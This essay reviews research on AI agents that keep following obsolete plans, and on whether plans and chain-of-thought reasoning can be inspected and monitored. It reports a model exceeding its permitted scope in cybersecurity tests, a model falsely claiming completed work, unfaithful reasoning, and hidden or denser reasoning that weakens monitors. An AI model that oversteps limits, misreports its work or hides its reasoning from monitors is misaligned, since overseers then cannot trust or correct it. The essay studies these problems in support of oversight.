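| What happens when the request changes | Requirements satisfied | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Agent simply continues | 64.7% | 50.3 |
| Request rewritten as one current version | 71.8% | 44.9 |
| History cleared | 64.8% | 53.6 |
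| History cleared and request rewritten | 66.3% | 52.8 |
| History cleared and browser reset | 58.6% | 59.7 |
| History cleared, browser reset and request rewritten | 52.5% | 61.5 |

Rewriting the request helped most when the agent kept its history and its place on the website, which suggests that a fresh context is not always better for deciding what to do next. The history may contain an old plan that misleads the agent, but it also contains what the agent has learned about the site, which a replanner given only a short summary could lose. However, the experiment rewrote the goal, not the plan, so the model still had to decide which steps to drop.

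### Plans that outlast the facts behind them

Sometimes the world changes while the goal stays the same. *STT-Arena* (2026) describes agents that stick to their original plan after such a change and call the same tools repeatedly. One agent kept retrying a route that had become blocked. The route no longer led to the goal, but the agent also received signs of failure, so even a simple repair should have made it try something else. Other agents noticed a failure but misread its cause, for example by treating a regulatory restriction as a technical fault.

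A change can also make a plan obsolete indirectly. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models recognize that stored information about a user is out of date. The models often accepted questions that assumed the old situation, and had trouble recognizing that one change invalidated related memories. An agent could similarly record a load time of 1.6 seconds but leave the now unnecessary step "build the image cache" on its list.

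Chen, Wang and Brinton (2026), in *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans*, built a check for this problem. One agent makes a plan and stores it with a link to the version of each requirement it used. Before another agent carries out an important action, software looks up the current versions. If F is the version behind the plan, C the version the acting agent holds and H the current version, the dangerous case is:

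C = H, but F ≠ H

When an agent has up-to-date information but an outdated plan, the software demands one new plan and blocks the action if that plan also fails the check. In 30 test workflows, the researchers changed a requirement after the agents had planned. Agents with the check completed all 30 correctly, while agents that only fetched the latest requirement acted on the old plan every time. However, the agents without the check received the new requirement only after choosing their action. The result therefore shows that the software works, but it is little evidence of whether a model would have ignored the change if it had seen it in time.

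The plan would need to link the image cache to the load time that justified it. If a new measurement replaced 3.1 seconds with 1.6, the versions would differ and the software would prompt a review. A change from 3.1 to 3.0 seconds would also prompt a review, so the model would still have to judge whether the cache was needed. To avoid needless reviews in a multi-agent game, *SyncPlan* (2026) trains a small detector to predict from changes in the game whether the current plan is still valid. Both designs work only if the relevant change has been recorded or observed.

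### The comparison that is missing

The table compares the main experiments by what made the old work obsolete and by the outside help they tested.

| Study | What changed | How the agent could find out | Outside help tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arike and colleagues | Subgoal completed | By checking a figure | None |
| Menon and colleagues | Subgoal completed, or goal reversed | By checking a figure, or rereading its instructions | None |
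| Wu and colleagues | Problem corrected | Correction inserted into its reasoning | A passage accepting the correction |
| *When Users Change Their Mind* | Request extended, corrected or partly withdrawn | User's message | None |
| Tack and colleagues | Details changed, or task replaced | User's message | Reminder or restatement at every turn |
| Zhang and colleagues, conversations | Requirements replaced or withdrawn | User's message | List of current requirements |
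| Zhang and colleagues, web tasks | Requirements added or replaced | User's message, sometimes with a condition to check | Rewritten request, cleared history or reset browser |
| Chen and colleagues | Requirement behind a stored plan changed | Software check | Forced replanning |

None of these studies tests the same reasoning model with and without a replanning step on a subgoal that has become obsolete without the model being told. The two trading experiments include such a subgoal but no replanning. The experiments with outside help mostly tell the agent about the change and restate the goal, but don't prompt it to check whether each remaining step still serves that goal.

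### An experiment with the image cache

The missing experiment could start from one recorded run. A reasoning model in a minimal scaffold receives the request to get a page under two seconds, measures 3.1 seconds, and builds half of an image cache. The page must still work without the cache, so that stopping costs nothing. The experimenter then copies the whole state, including the model's earlier reasoning, and continues each copy under one of four conditions:

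1. **No added call.** The model carries on in its ordinary loop.
2. **Reminder.** Every five steps, an extra call restates the two-second target and the latest measurement and gives the model room to think, but doesn't mention the plan.
3. **Advisory review.** An equally long call restates the same facts and asks which remaining steps are still needed. The answer goes into the model's context.
4. **Binding review.** The call is the same, but the scaffold removes any step that the review rejects.

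Each condition then includes the devaluation test. In half of the condition's copies, a colleague's change has brought the measured time down to 1.6 seconds, and in the other half it is still 3.1 seconds.

The main measure is how much of the remaining cache work the agent avoids. If finishing would take 20 more steps and the agent stops after 5, it has avoided 75 percent. An agent that stops whenever anyone asks about its plan would also score well on this, so the experimenter has to subtract the work it wrongly avoids when the cache is still needed:

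protection = share avoided at 1.6 seconds − share avoided at 3.1 seconds

In an invented example, the agent without any added call avoids 60 percent of the work at 1.6 seconds and 5 percent at 3.1 seconds. With a review, it avoids 85 and 35 percent. The review makes the agent stop more often, but protection, the difference between the two percentages, falls from 55 to 50 points. Counting abandoned caches therefore isn't enough, and the experimenter should also count tokens.

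If explicit replanning still matters, both reviews should give more protection than the reminder, and the difference should remain when a newer model replaces the old one. If reasoning models now replan on their own, all four conditions should give nearly the same protection, and any gap should shrink as the model gets more room to reason. If the reminder works as well as the reviews, the model only needed to be reminded of the goal. If only the binding review helps, the model can judge the cache correctly but doesn't act on its judgement, which is how Qwen3-235B failed with its stocks.

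Varying the length of the history could also help separate the two sides. The experimenter could start the copies after 10, 40 or 160 steps of work on the cache, always with 20 steps left to do. The work already done has no bearing on whether to continue, so an agent that stops less often after 160 steps is either copying its past behaviour or giving weight to effort it can't recover. If so, a fifth condition, in which the reviewer sees the goal, the plan and the latest results but not the history, should help most after 160 steps. However, clearing the history brought little benefit in *DynaRev*, which is a reason to doubt that it would.

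This experiment would need far fewer runs than one that measured task success. If 70 percent of agents stop early without a review and 85 percent do with one, about 120 runs at 1.6 seconds in each condition would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 percent significance level. The runs should cover many different tasks, because repeated runs of one task would mostly measure how the model handles caches.

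The wording of the request is the hardest part to get right. If the developer asks only for a page that loads in under two seconds, an agent that finishes the cache may reasonably believe extra speed is welcome. If the developer also asks for no unnecessary changes, that partly prompts the behavior the experiment is testing. The experimenter could use both wordings and, after each run, ask a copy of the agent what it thought the developer wanted.

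## Where the plan can be inspected

An experiment like this would show how often an agent finishes a cache that nobody needs. To explain a single run, a developer also has to find out what plan the agent was following and why. This leads to another argument for explicit replanning, which doesn't depend on success rates:

1. A plan in the scaffold is a separate text, which people can read and software can log or block.
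2. A model that plans internally doesn't have to produce such a text.
3. When a model plans internally, its mistakes about whether a step still serves the goal are therefore harder to see.

The conclusion is about whether plans can be inspected, not how good they are. A reasoning model might build fewer unneeded caches than an agent with a replanner, yet give its developer less evidence of why it built each one.

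### An argument older than reasoning models

*The spectrum* (2022), an essay by the research nonprofit Ought, makes an early form of this argument. It contrasts supervising outcomes, where developers adjust every part of a system to improve a final score, with supervising the process, where they divide a task into steps that make sense on their own and judge each one. For example, to find out whether iron supplements help, a system could list candidate studies, check each for relevance, random assignment and bias, and combine those that pass. If the answer is wrong, an observer can look for the faulty step.

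Ought expected strong pressure towards supervising outcomes. A developer can start with a sensible division of the work and then train the whole system on one score. The score improves, but training changes what the parts do until "they can't be interpreted in isolation anymore". The essay's example is MuZero, a program that learned to play Go, chess and shogi. One part looks like a model of the game because it takes a state and a move and outputs the next state. But it was trained only to help MuZero choose good moves and to be consistent with the other parts, so its "states" need not correspond to anything on the board.

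Ought's warning fits reasoning models, whose developers often reward only the result, but it can also apply to a scaffold's plan. Suppose a developer trains a model inside a scaffold that requires a plan file, and rewards only the finished web page. Nothing in that training keeps the file accurate, so it could become a formality. The first premise is more likely to hold when the developer only prompts the planner and never trains it together with the executor. Sang and colleagues credit such pipeline-based agents with "a degree of interpretability", but also consider them rigid and brittle.

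### Whether the agent follows the plan that people read

A plan file is informative only if the agent follows it, and it explains the agent's behaviour only if the reasons written in it are the real ones. Agents often don't follow a plan that is merely in their context. On three of the four benchmarks Oota and colleagues used, only 22 to 45 percent of runs preserved the plan. When software enforces the plan, a reader at least knows which job the scaffold has assigned.

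An observer can check whether a plan affects an agent's behavior by editing the plan. Human-written plans steered Paglieri and colleagues' fully trained agent but not the ones trained only by imitation, so how much a written plan controls behavior can vary between agents.

The reasons are harder to check, and many plan files contain none. The to-do item "Build the image cache" is readable but leaves out the two-second target, so a reader can't tell that the step has become pointless. Even a stated reason, such as "because the images are slow", could come from habit.

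A replanner leaves a more useful record. Each review is a separate call with a short prompt, so a log of the call contains all the task-specific evidence the replanner had and the list it produced. If the prompt includes the 1.6-second measurement and the new list still includes the cache, the developer knows that the judgement failed. If the measurement is missing, the scaffold failed to pass it on. An agent that reasons throughout a long session could have made the same mistake at any of a hundred points. Explicit replanning therefore narrows down where a mistake happened, although the judgement still takes place inside a model.

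### What written reasoning reveals

A model that plans internally may still write a lot. Its reasoning can include things a plan file leaves out, such as doubts, rejected alternatives and reactions to a new measurement.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges where internet access appeared to be on by accident. In a subset of runs chosen as likely to go out of bounds, Astra considered the permitted scope in its reasoning every time, and often exceeded it anyway. Its actions alone would not have shown whether it had overlooked the limits or considered and ignored them. For an unneeded cache, a developer could use the same distinction to decide whether to improve the agent's information or its willingness to act on it.

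Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. They counted how often a model's reasoning mentioned the hint when the model had switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent.

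Planted hints are artificial, and following one takes little thought. But *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning in prompts without them. One sign was that a model gave the same answer to two questions that logically required different answers, and justified it with a different argument each time. Reasoning models were generally more faithful than other models, but not entirely faithful.

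A plan required by a scaffold isn't necessarily more faithful than this reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier study suggesting that a model's reasoning may be more faithful than its visible output. If so, a developer who wants to know why an agent is still building a cache might learn more from its reasoning than from its plan file.

### From faithfulness to monitorability

In December 2025, *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) proposed a less demanding standard than faithfulness. The test is whether a monitor, usually another language model, can correctly predict a particular property of an agent's behaviour from what the monitor can see. The reasoning doesn't have to be complete for this. For example, a model can leave "2 × 2 = 4" out of a long multiplication without confusing a monitor that also knows it (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Open Sourcing Monitorability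 Evaluations*).

Monitoring fails if the relevant information is missing or the monitor can't understand it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures these two problems separately, as coverage and legibility. A note reading "1.6, continue" might be legible but has poor coverage, because it doesn't explain why the agent is continuing.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give two reasons to expect a model's written reasoning to contain useful information. On a hard enough task, the model can't do all the necessary computation before it writes the next word, so it has to use the text as working memory. On easier tasks, it may still tend to write out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to. They call this a fragile opportunity for safety, because changes in training or model design could remove it.

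Whether a review of the image cache appears in writing depends mostly on the model's tendency to write things out, because comparing 1.6 seconds with 2 takes hardly any computation and carrying on with the next step requires no comparison. In one of Guan and colleagues' tests, all of an agent's tools failed and the agent could claim to have done the work anyway. The lie was so simple that the written reasoning sometimes gave no sign of it.

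### Measuring whether reasoning explains behaviour

Guan and colleagues score monitorability with two rates:

score = true positive rate × true negative rate

Suppose a monitor must identify runs where an agent continued with an unneeded cache. If it recognizes 80 percent of those runs and correctly clears 90 percent of the others, its score is the product of the two rates, 0.72. A monitor that flags every run scores 0, and one that flags half of all runs at random scores 0.25. Unlike accuracy, this score doesn't change just because the behaviour becomes more or less common.

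Some of their tests check whether a monitor can identify how a model solved a problem. Experts first list the known routes to the answer. One physics problem gives the distance that a muon, a short-lived particle, travels before it decays, and asks for the muon's speed. The experts found three routes, each based on different results from relativity. If the model answers correctly but the monitor can't find any of these routes in its reasoning, the reasoning doesn't adequately record the method. These tests come close to checking what plan a model followed, but nobody can list all the reasonable ways to speed up a web page, so we can't infer an agent's plan from the fact that the page is fast.

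Other tests resemble outcome devaluation. The researchers change one thing in the model's input and ask the monitor whether the change influenced the model's behaviour. A developer could do this with the load time. Suppose that 60 percent of an agent's copies stop building the cache when the page takes 1.6 seconds, and 5 percent stop when it takes 3.1. Some copies in the first group might have stopped anyway, so the developer can't tell exactly which ones the measurement influenced. But under Guan and colleagues' assumption that the change never makes the behaviour less likely, it must explain at least this share of the stops:

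(0.60 − 0.05) / 0.60 ≈ 0.92

A monitor would have to trace at least 92 percent of those stops to the new measurement to get full marks for sensitivity. Tracing 46 percent would earn half marks.

This method can show whether an agent's reasoning explains why it stopped. It can't score the reasoning of a copy that carries on at 1.6 seconds, which is the failure at issue here, because that copy behaves just like most copies at 3.1 seconds. The new measurement hasn't changed its behaviour, so there is no change for its reasoning to explain.

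### The decline in monitorability in 2026

Guan and colleagues found in 2025 that most of the models they tested were fairly monitorable, and that longer reasoning generally made them easier to monitor. Monitors given only the reasoning did much better than monitors given only actions and final answers. More reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability.

Astra's system card reports a substantial decline in the performance of a monitor that reads only the model's reasoning. The monitor did worse with Astra than with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote less. Its shorter reasoning often left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed, and was more often empty or nearly empty. In three tests, the gap largely closed when Astra and Sol wrote equally long reasoning.

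In two other tests, Astra remained harder to monitor even when its reasoning was long. In one, the model had to diagnose a patient from case notes, sometimes with the patient's own opinion added. That opinion influenced Astra's answers, but its reasoning contained what OpenAI describes as an "independent-looking rationale". The same kind of rationale would be a concern in an agent that builds caches out of habit. However, Astra's final answers mentioned the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did, so they included some of the information missing from its reasoning.

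Astra also did better than Sol, on average, when the monitor saw only actions and final answers. But it generally did worse when the monitor saw everything, which is how OpenAI monitors its models in practice.

A model that can do more without written reasoning has less need to write down its plans. With reasoning switched off, Astra could do far more tasks than earlier models. The UK AI Security Institute's results suggest that the length of task it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI doesn't plan to offer this setting, but a model with that ability may also write less when reasoning is on.

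Measurement errors can also make monitorability appear to decline. In April 2026, Guan and colleagues re-examined a test in which monitorability had seemed to fall late in training. The test looked for deliberate wrong answers, but the model had almost stopped giving them, and many of the remaining wrong answers were probably ordinary mistakes. The researchers now use 60 percent of the samples for each problem to check for a real effect, and the rest to measure monitorability. OpenAI used this stricter method for Astra, so the same error probably doesn't explain Astra's decline.

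Anthropic, like OpenAI, has reported less readable reasoning in a newer model. In June 2026, it described the reasoning text of Claude Mythos 5 as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of its earlier models. Developers have some control over this. Guan and colleagues found that a smaller model on high reasoning effort could often match the performance of a larger one on low effort. The smaller model's reasoning was more monitorable, but it used more computing power overall.

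### Who can read the reasoning

Most of these measurements use the full text of a model's reasoning, which many agent developers never see. In December 2025, the only prominent models from other companies that Guan and colleagues could test were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small version of DeepSeek-R1, because their full reasoning was available through an API. Google's Gemini 2.5 and 3 models and Anthropic's Claude 4 models provided only summaries. Codex also gets only a readable summary.

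A summary could report that the agent "continued work on image performance" and leave out a remark that the page was already fast enough. A developer who reads only the summary then knows less than one with a complete plan file. For these models, the second premise holds in practice even if the model writes out every consideration, because the developer can't read that text.

Outside evaluators sometimes face the same restriction. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, could read Astra's reasoning for two of its three days of testing. It compared Astra with the older GPT-5.5 because it could not read GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning.

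OpenAI can read all of this reasoning, and monitors Astra whenever customers use it with tools. But OpenAI is looking for harmful or unauthorized behaviour, so it would be unlikely to flag an unnecessary cache. The developer, who would care about the cache, has only the summary.

Competition gives companies a reason to keep reasoning hidden. A rival can train a smaller model on a larger one's output, including its reasoning (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*). OpenAI has promised to publish monitorability results for future reasoning models as long as monitoring reasoning remains important to its safety strategy. Customers could learn from these results how informative the reasoning is in general, but the results wouldn't let them read the reasoning for a particular run.

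### Plans found in activations

If the text doesn't contain the plan, an observer might look for it in the model's activations. Researchers have found plans this way in small settings. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Nobody had programmed the network to plan or given it a separate model of the game.

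The researchers trained simple classifiers called probes to predict the network's future moves from its activations. For each square on the board, one probe predicted whether the player would later step onto it and from which direction, and another did the same for box pushes. Together, these predictions mapped the route the network was going to take. As the network processed the puzzle, the map developed in a way that resembled a search working forwards from the boxes and backwards from their destinations at the same time.

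A probe can pick up information that the network doesn't use, so Bush and colleagues also changed the activations to represent a different plan. The network's moves changed to match, which showed that this representation helped to cause its behaviour. Few plan files have been shown by a similar test to influence what an agent does.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports a much shorter plan in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers asked the model to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before Claude began the second line, its activations already represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a line that led naturally to that word. Claude had evidently chosen the last word in advance and used it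 to shape the words before it.

Both experiments are a long way from reading a coding agent's plan. In Sokoban, the researchers knew what kind of information to look for and could define it for every square, while the couplet only required looking one line ahead. A plan to make a web page faster might involve dozens of subgoals, and researchers would need to find both "build a cache" and the link from the cache to the two-second target. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave them a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

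A long agent plan may not exist as a single object in the activations. Because a model keeps no memory between calls, it has to rederive any part of the plan that isn't in its context. For example, a model building a cache might re-create the intention to finish it at each step because the recent history is about caches. An observer could then find the next action in the activations but no stored reason for it.

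Developers can already look for simpler states in frontier models, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). Anthropic used an investigator with interpretability tools to review transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2 for signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test. In 43 percent of the transcripts, a judge found that this state was connected to a concrete choice, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic's wording makes the true frequency unclear and that the company doesn't estimate how much the state changes Claude's behaviour.

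A developer could use a similar method to check whether an agent internally represents the two-second target as met while it keeps building the cache. This is a narrower question than what the agent's plan is, and probably an easier one. But the method requires access to the model's activations, which customers of a proprietary model don't have.

### Reasoning in hidden vectors

Some models can do part of their reasoning in hidden vectors, the lists of numbers passed between a network's layers, instead of writing it down. In an ordinary transformer, each token passes through the layers once, and results from the last layers can reach the first layers again only through the tokens the model writes. A long chain of reasoning therefore has to pass through text.

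In a looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, some layers run several times before the model writes the next token. Each pass works on numbers from the previous pass, which nobody can read as words. Kahn reports studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90 percent less computing power.

"Opaque serial depth" is the longest chain of computation a model can do without putting any of it into readable form. To illustrate roughly with invented numbers, an ordinary model with 100 layers can do 100 steps in a row for each token. If a block of 20 of those layers runs four times, the chain grows to 80 + (20 × 4) = 160 steps. The model can then do more work between words, but it still has to write something down to reason for much longer. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, has proposed a way to calculate a measure of this kind and wants companies to disclose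 how much hidden reasoning their designs allow.

At least one frontier model uses this technique. In September 2026, The Information reported that part of Astra was a looped transformer. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had limited the looping so that Astra's reasoning stayed legible. He expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to such design changes.

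The hidden reasoning in such a model is probably limited. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* points out that extra loops on the same token presumably stop helping eventually, and that Astra doesn't build up an unlimited hidden memory over a whole run. But in some looped designs, the early passes on a new token can use results from the late passes on previous tokens. Hidden reasoning could then continue from one token to the next, so limiting loops per token might not limit the reasoning's total length.

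Looping may not be the reason Astra writes less. Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, notes that reusing layers adds hidden computation before the next token, but so does making a model larger. Either change could reduce how much text the model needs. OpenAI's figures show that Astra's reasoning became shorter, but they don't separate the effect of its design from the effects of its size and training.

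Several of the experts Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra than about the precedent it sets, because other companies might use more looping. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs a forecasting nonprofit, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning. Both men co-wrote the 2025 paper that called the opportunity fragile.

For the image cache, the number of loops hardly matters, because an ordinary model can already compare 1.6 with 2 without writing anything. Hidden reasoning would matter more for complicated decisions, such as whether to finish a half-connected cache or undo all of its steps. Today's models would probably write out at least part of the reasoning for such a decision, but a model with enough hidden depth could do all of it internally and write only "continue".

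Text the model has written can also disappear from its context. Kahn describes Prefix Sliding, a technique that keeps the original prompt and the last several thousand tokens of reasoning but discards much of the text between them. In the web-page task, the two-second target would stay in context, but the reason for building the cache might not. The developer could keep the discarded text in a log, but the agent would no longer be working from it.

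### A required plan as a point for review

Supporters of explicit replanning can accept that a plan may not reveal how the model reached its decision. Requiring a plan still lets a person or a program object before the agent acts, as users do when they reject a plan in Claude Code. If the scaffold enforces the corrected plan, the developer can stop the agent from building an unnecessary cache without knowing why it proposed one.

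Requiring an answer can also produce information the model would otherwise leave out. In a preliminary experiment, Guan and colleagues asked models follow-up questions about what they had done and showed the monitor the reasoning behind the replies. This substantially improved monitorability in many tests. A developer could similarly use a replanning call to ask which measurement makes each remaining step necessary. An agent that had written nothing about the cache would then have to make a specific claim, such as "the page is still too slow", and the developer could check it against the 1.6-second measurement.

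However, the answer may not explain the agent's earlier behaviour. The model writes it in a new call, using the record of its work, and could give a reason that played no part in its decision. If it replies that traffic may double next month, the developer can judge whether that justifies the cache, but can't tell whether the agent had considered traffic before. The answer can still help the developer decide what to do with this cache, but it is less useful for predicting whether the agent will drop the next unneeded step in a run that nobody reviews.

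A required plan also reveals little about decisions within a step. If "build the image cache" is one item, the model still decides how much to build, what to test and when to stop, and those decisions appear only in its reasoning and actions. Smaller items would expose more of these decisions but give the reviewer more to read, and people who have to approve many small requests soon become less careful.

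Even without a plan, a log of the agent's actions contains much of the evidence. It shows the request for a load time under two seconds, the new measurement of 1.6 seconds, and the edits to the cache that followed. A program could detect the unnecessary work from these entries if the log also recorded that the cache had no other purpose. Ordinary action logs don't record purposes, but a scaffold can require the agent to write one alongside each step. Chen, Wang and Brinton's software does something similar by linking each plan to the requirements behind it.
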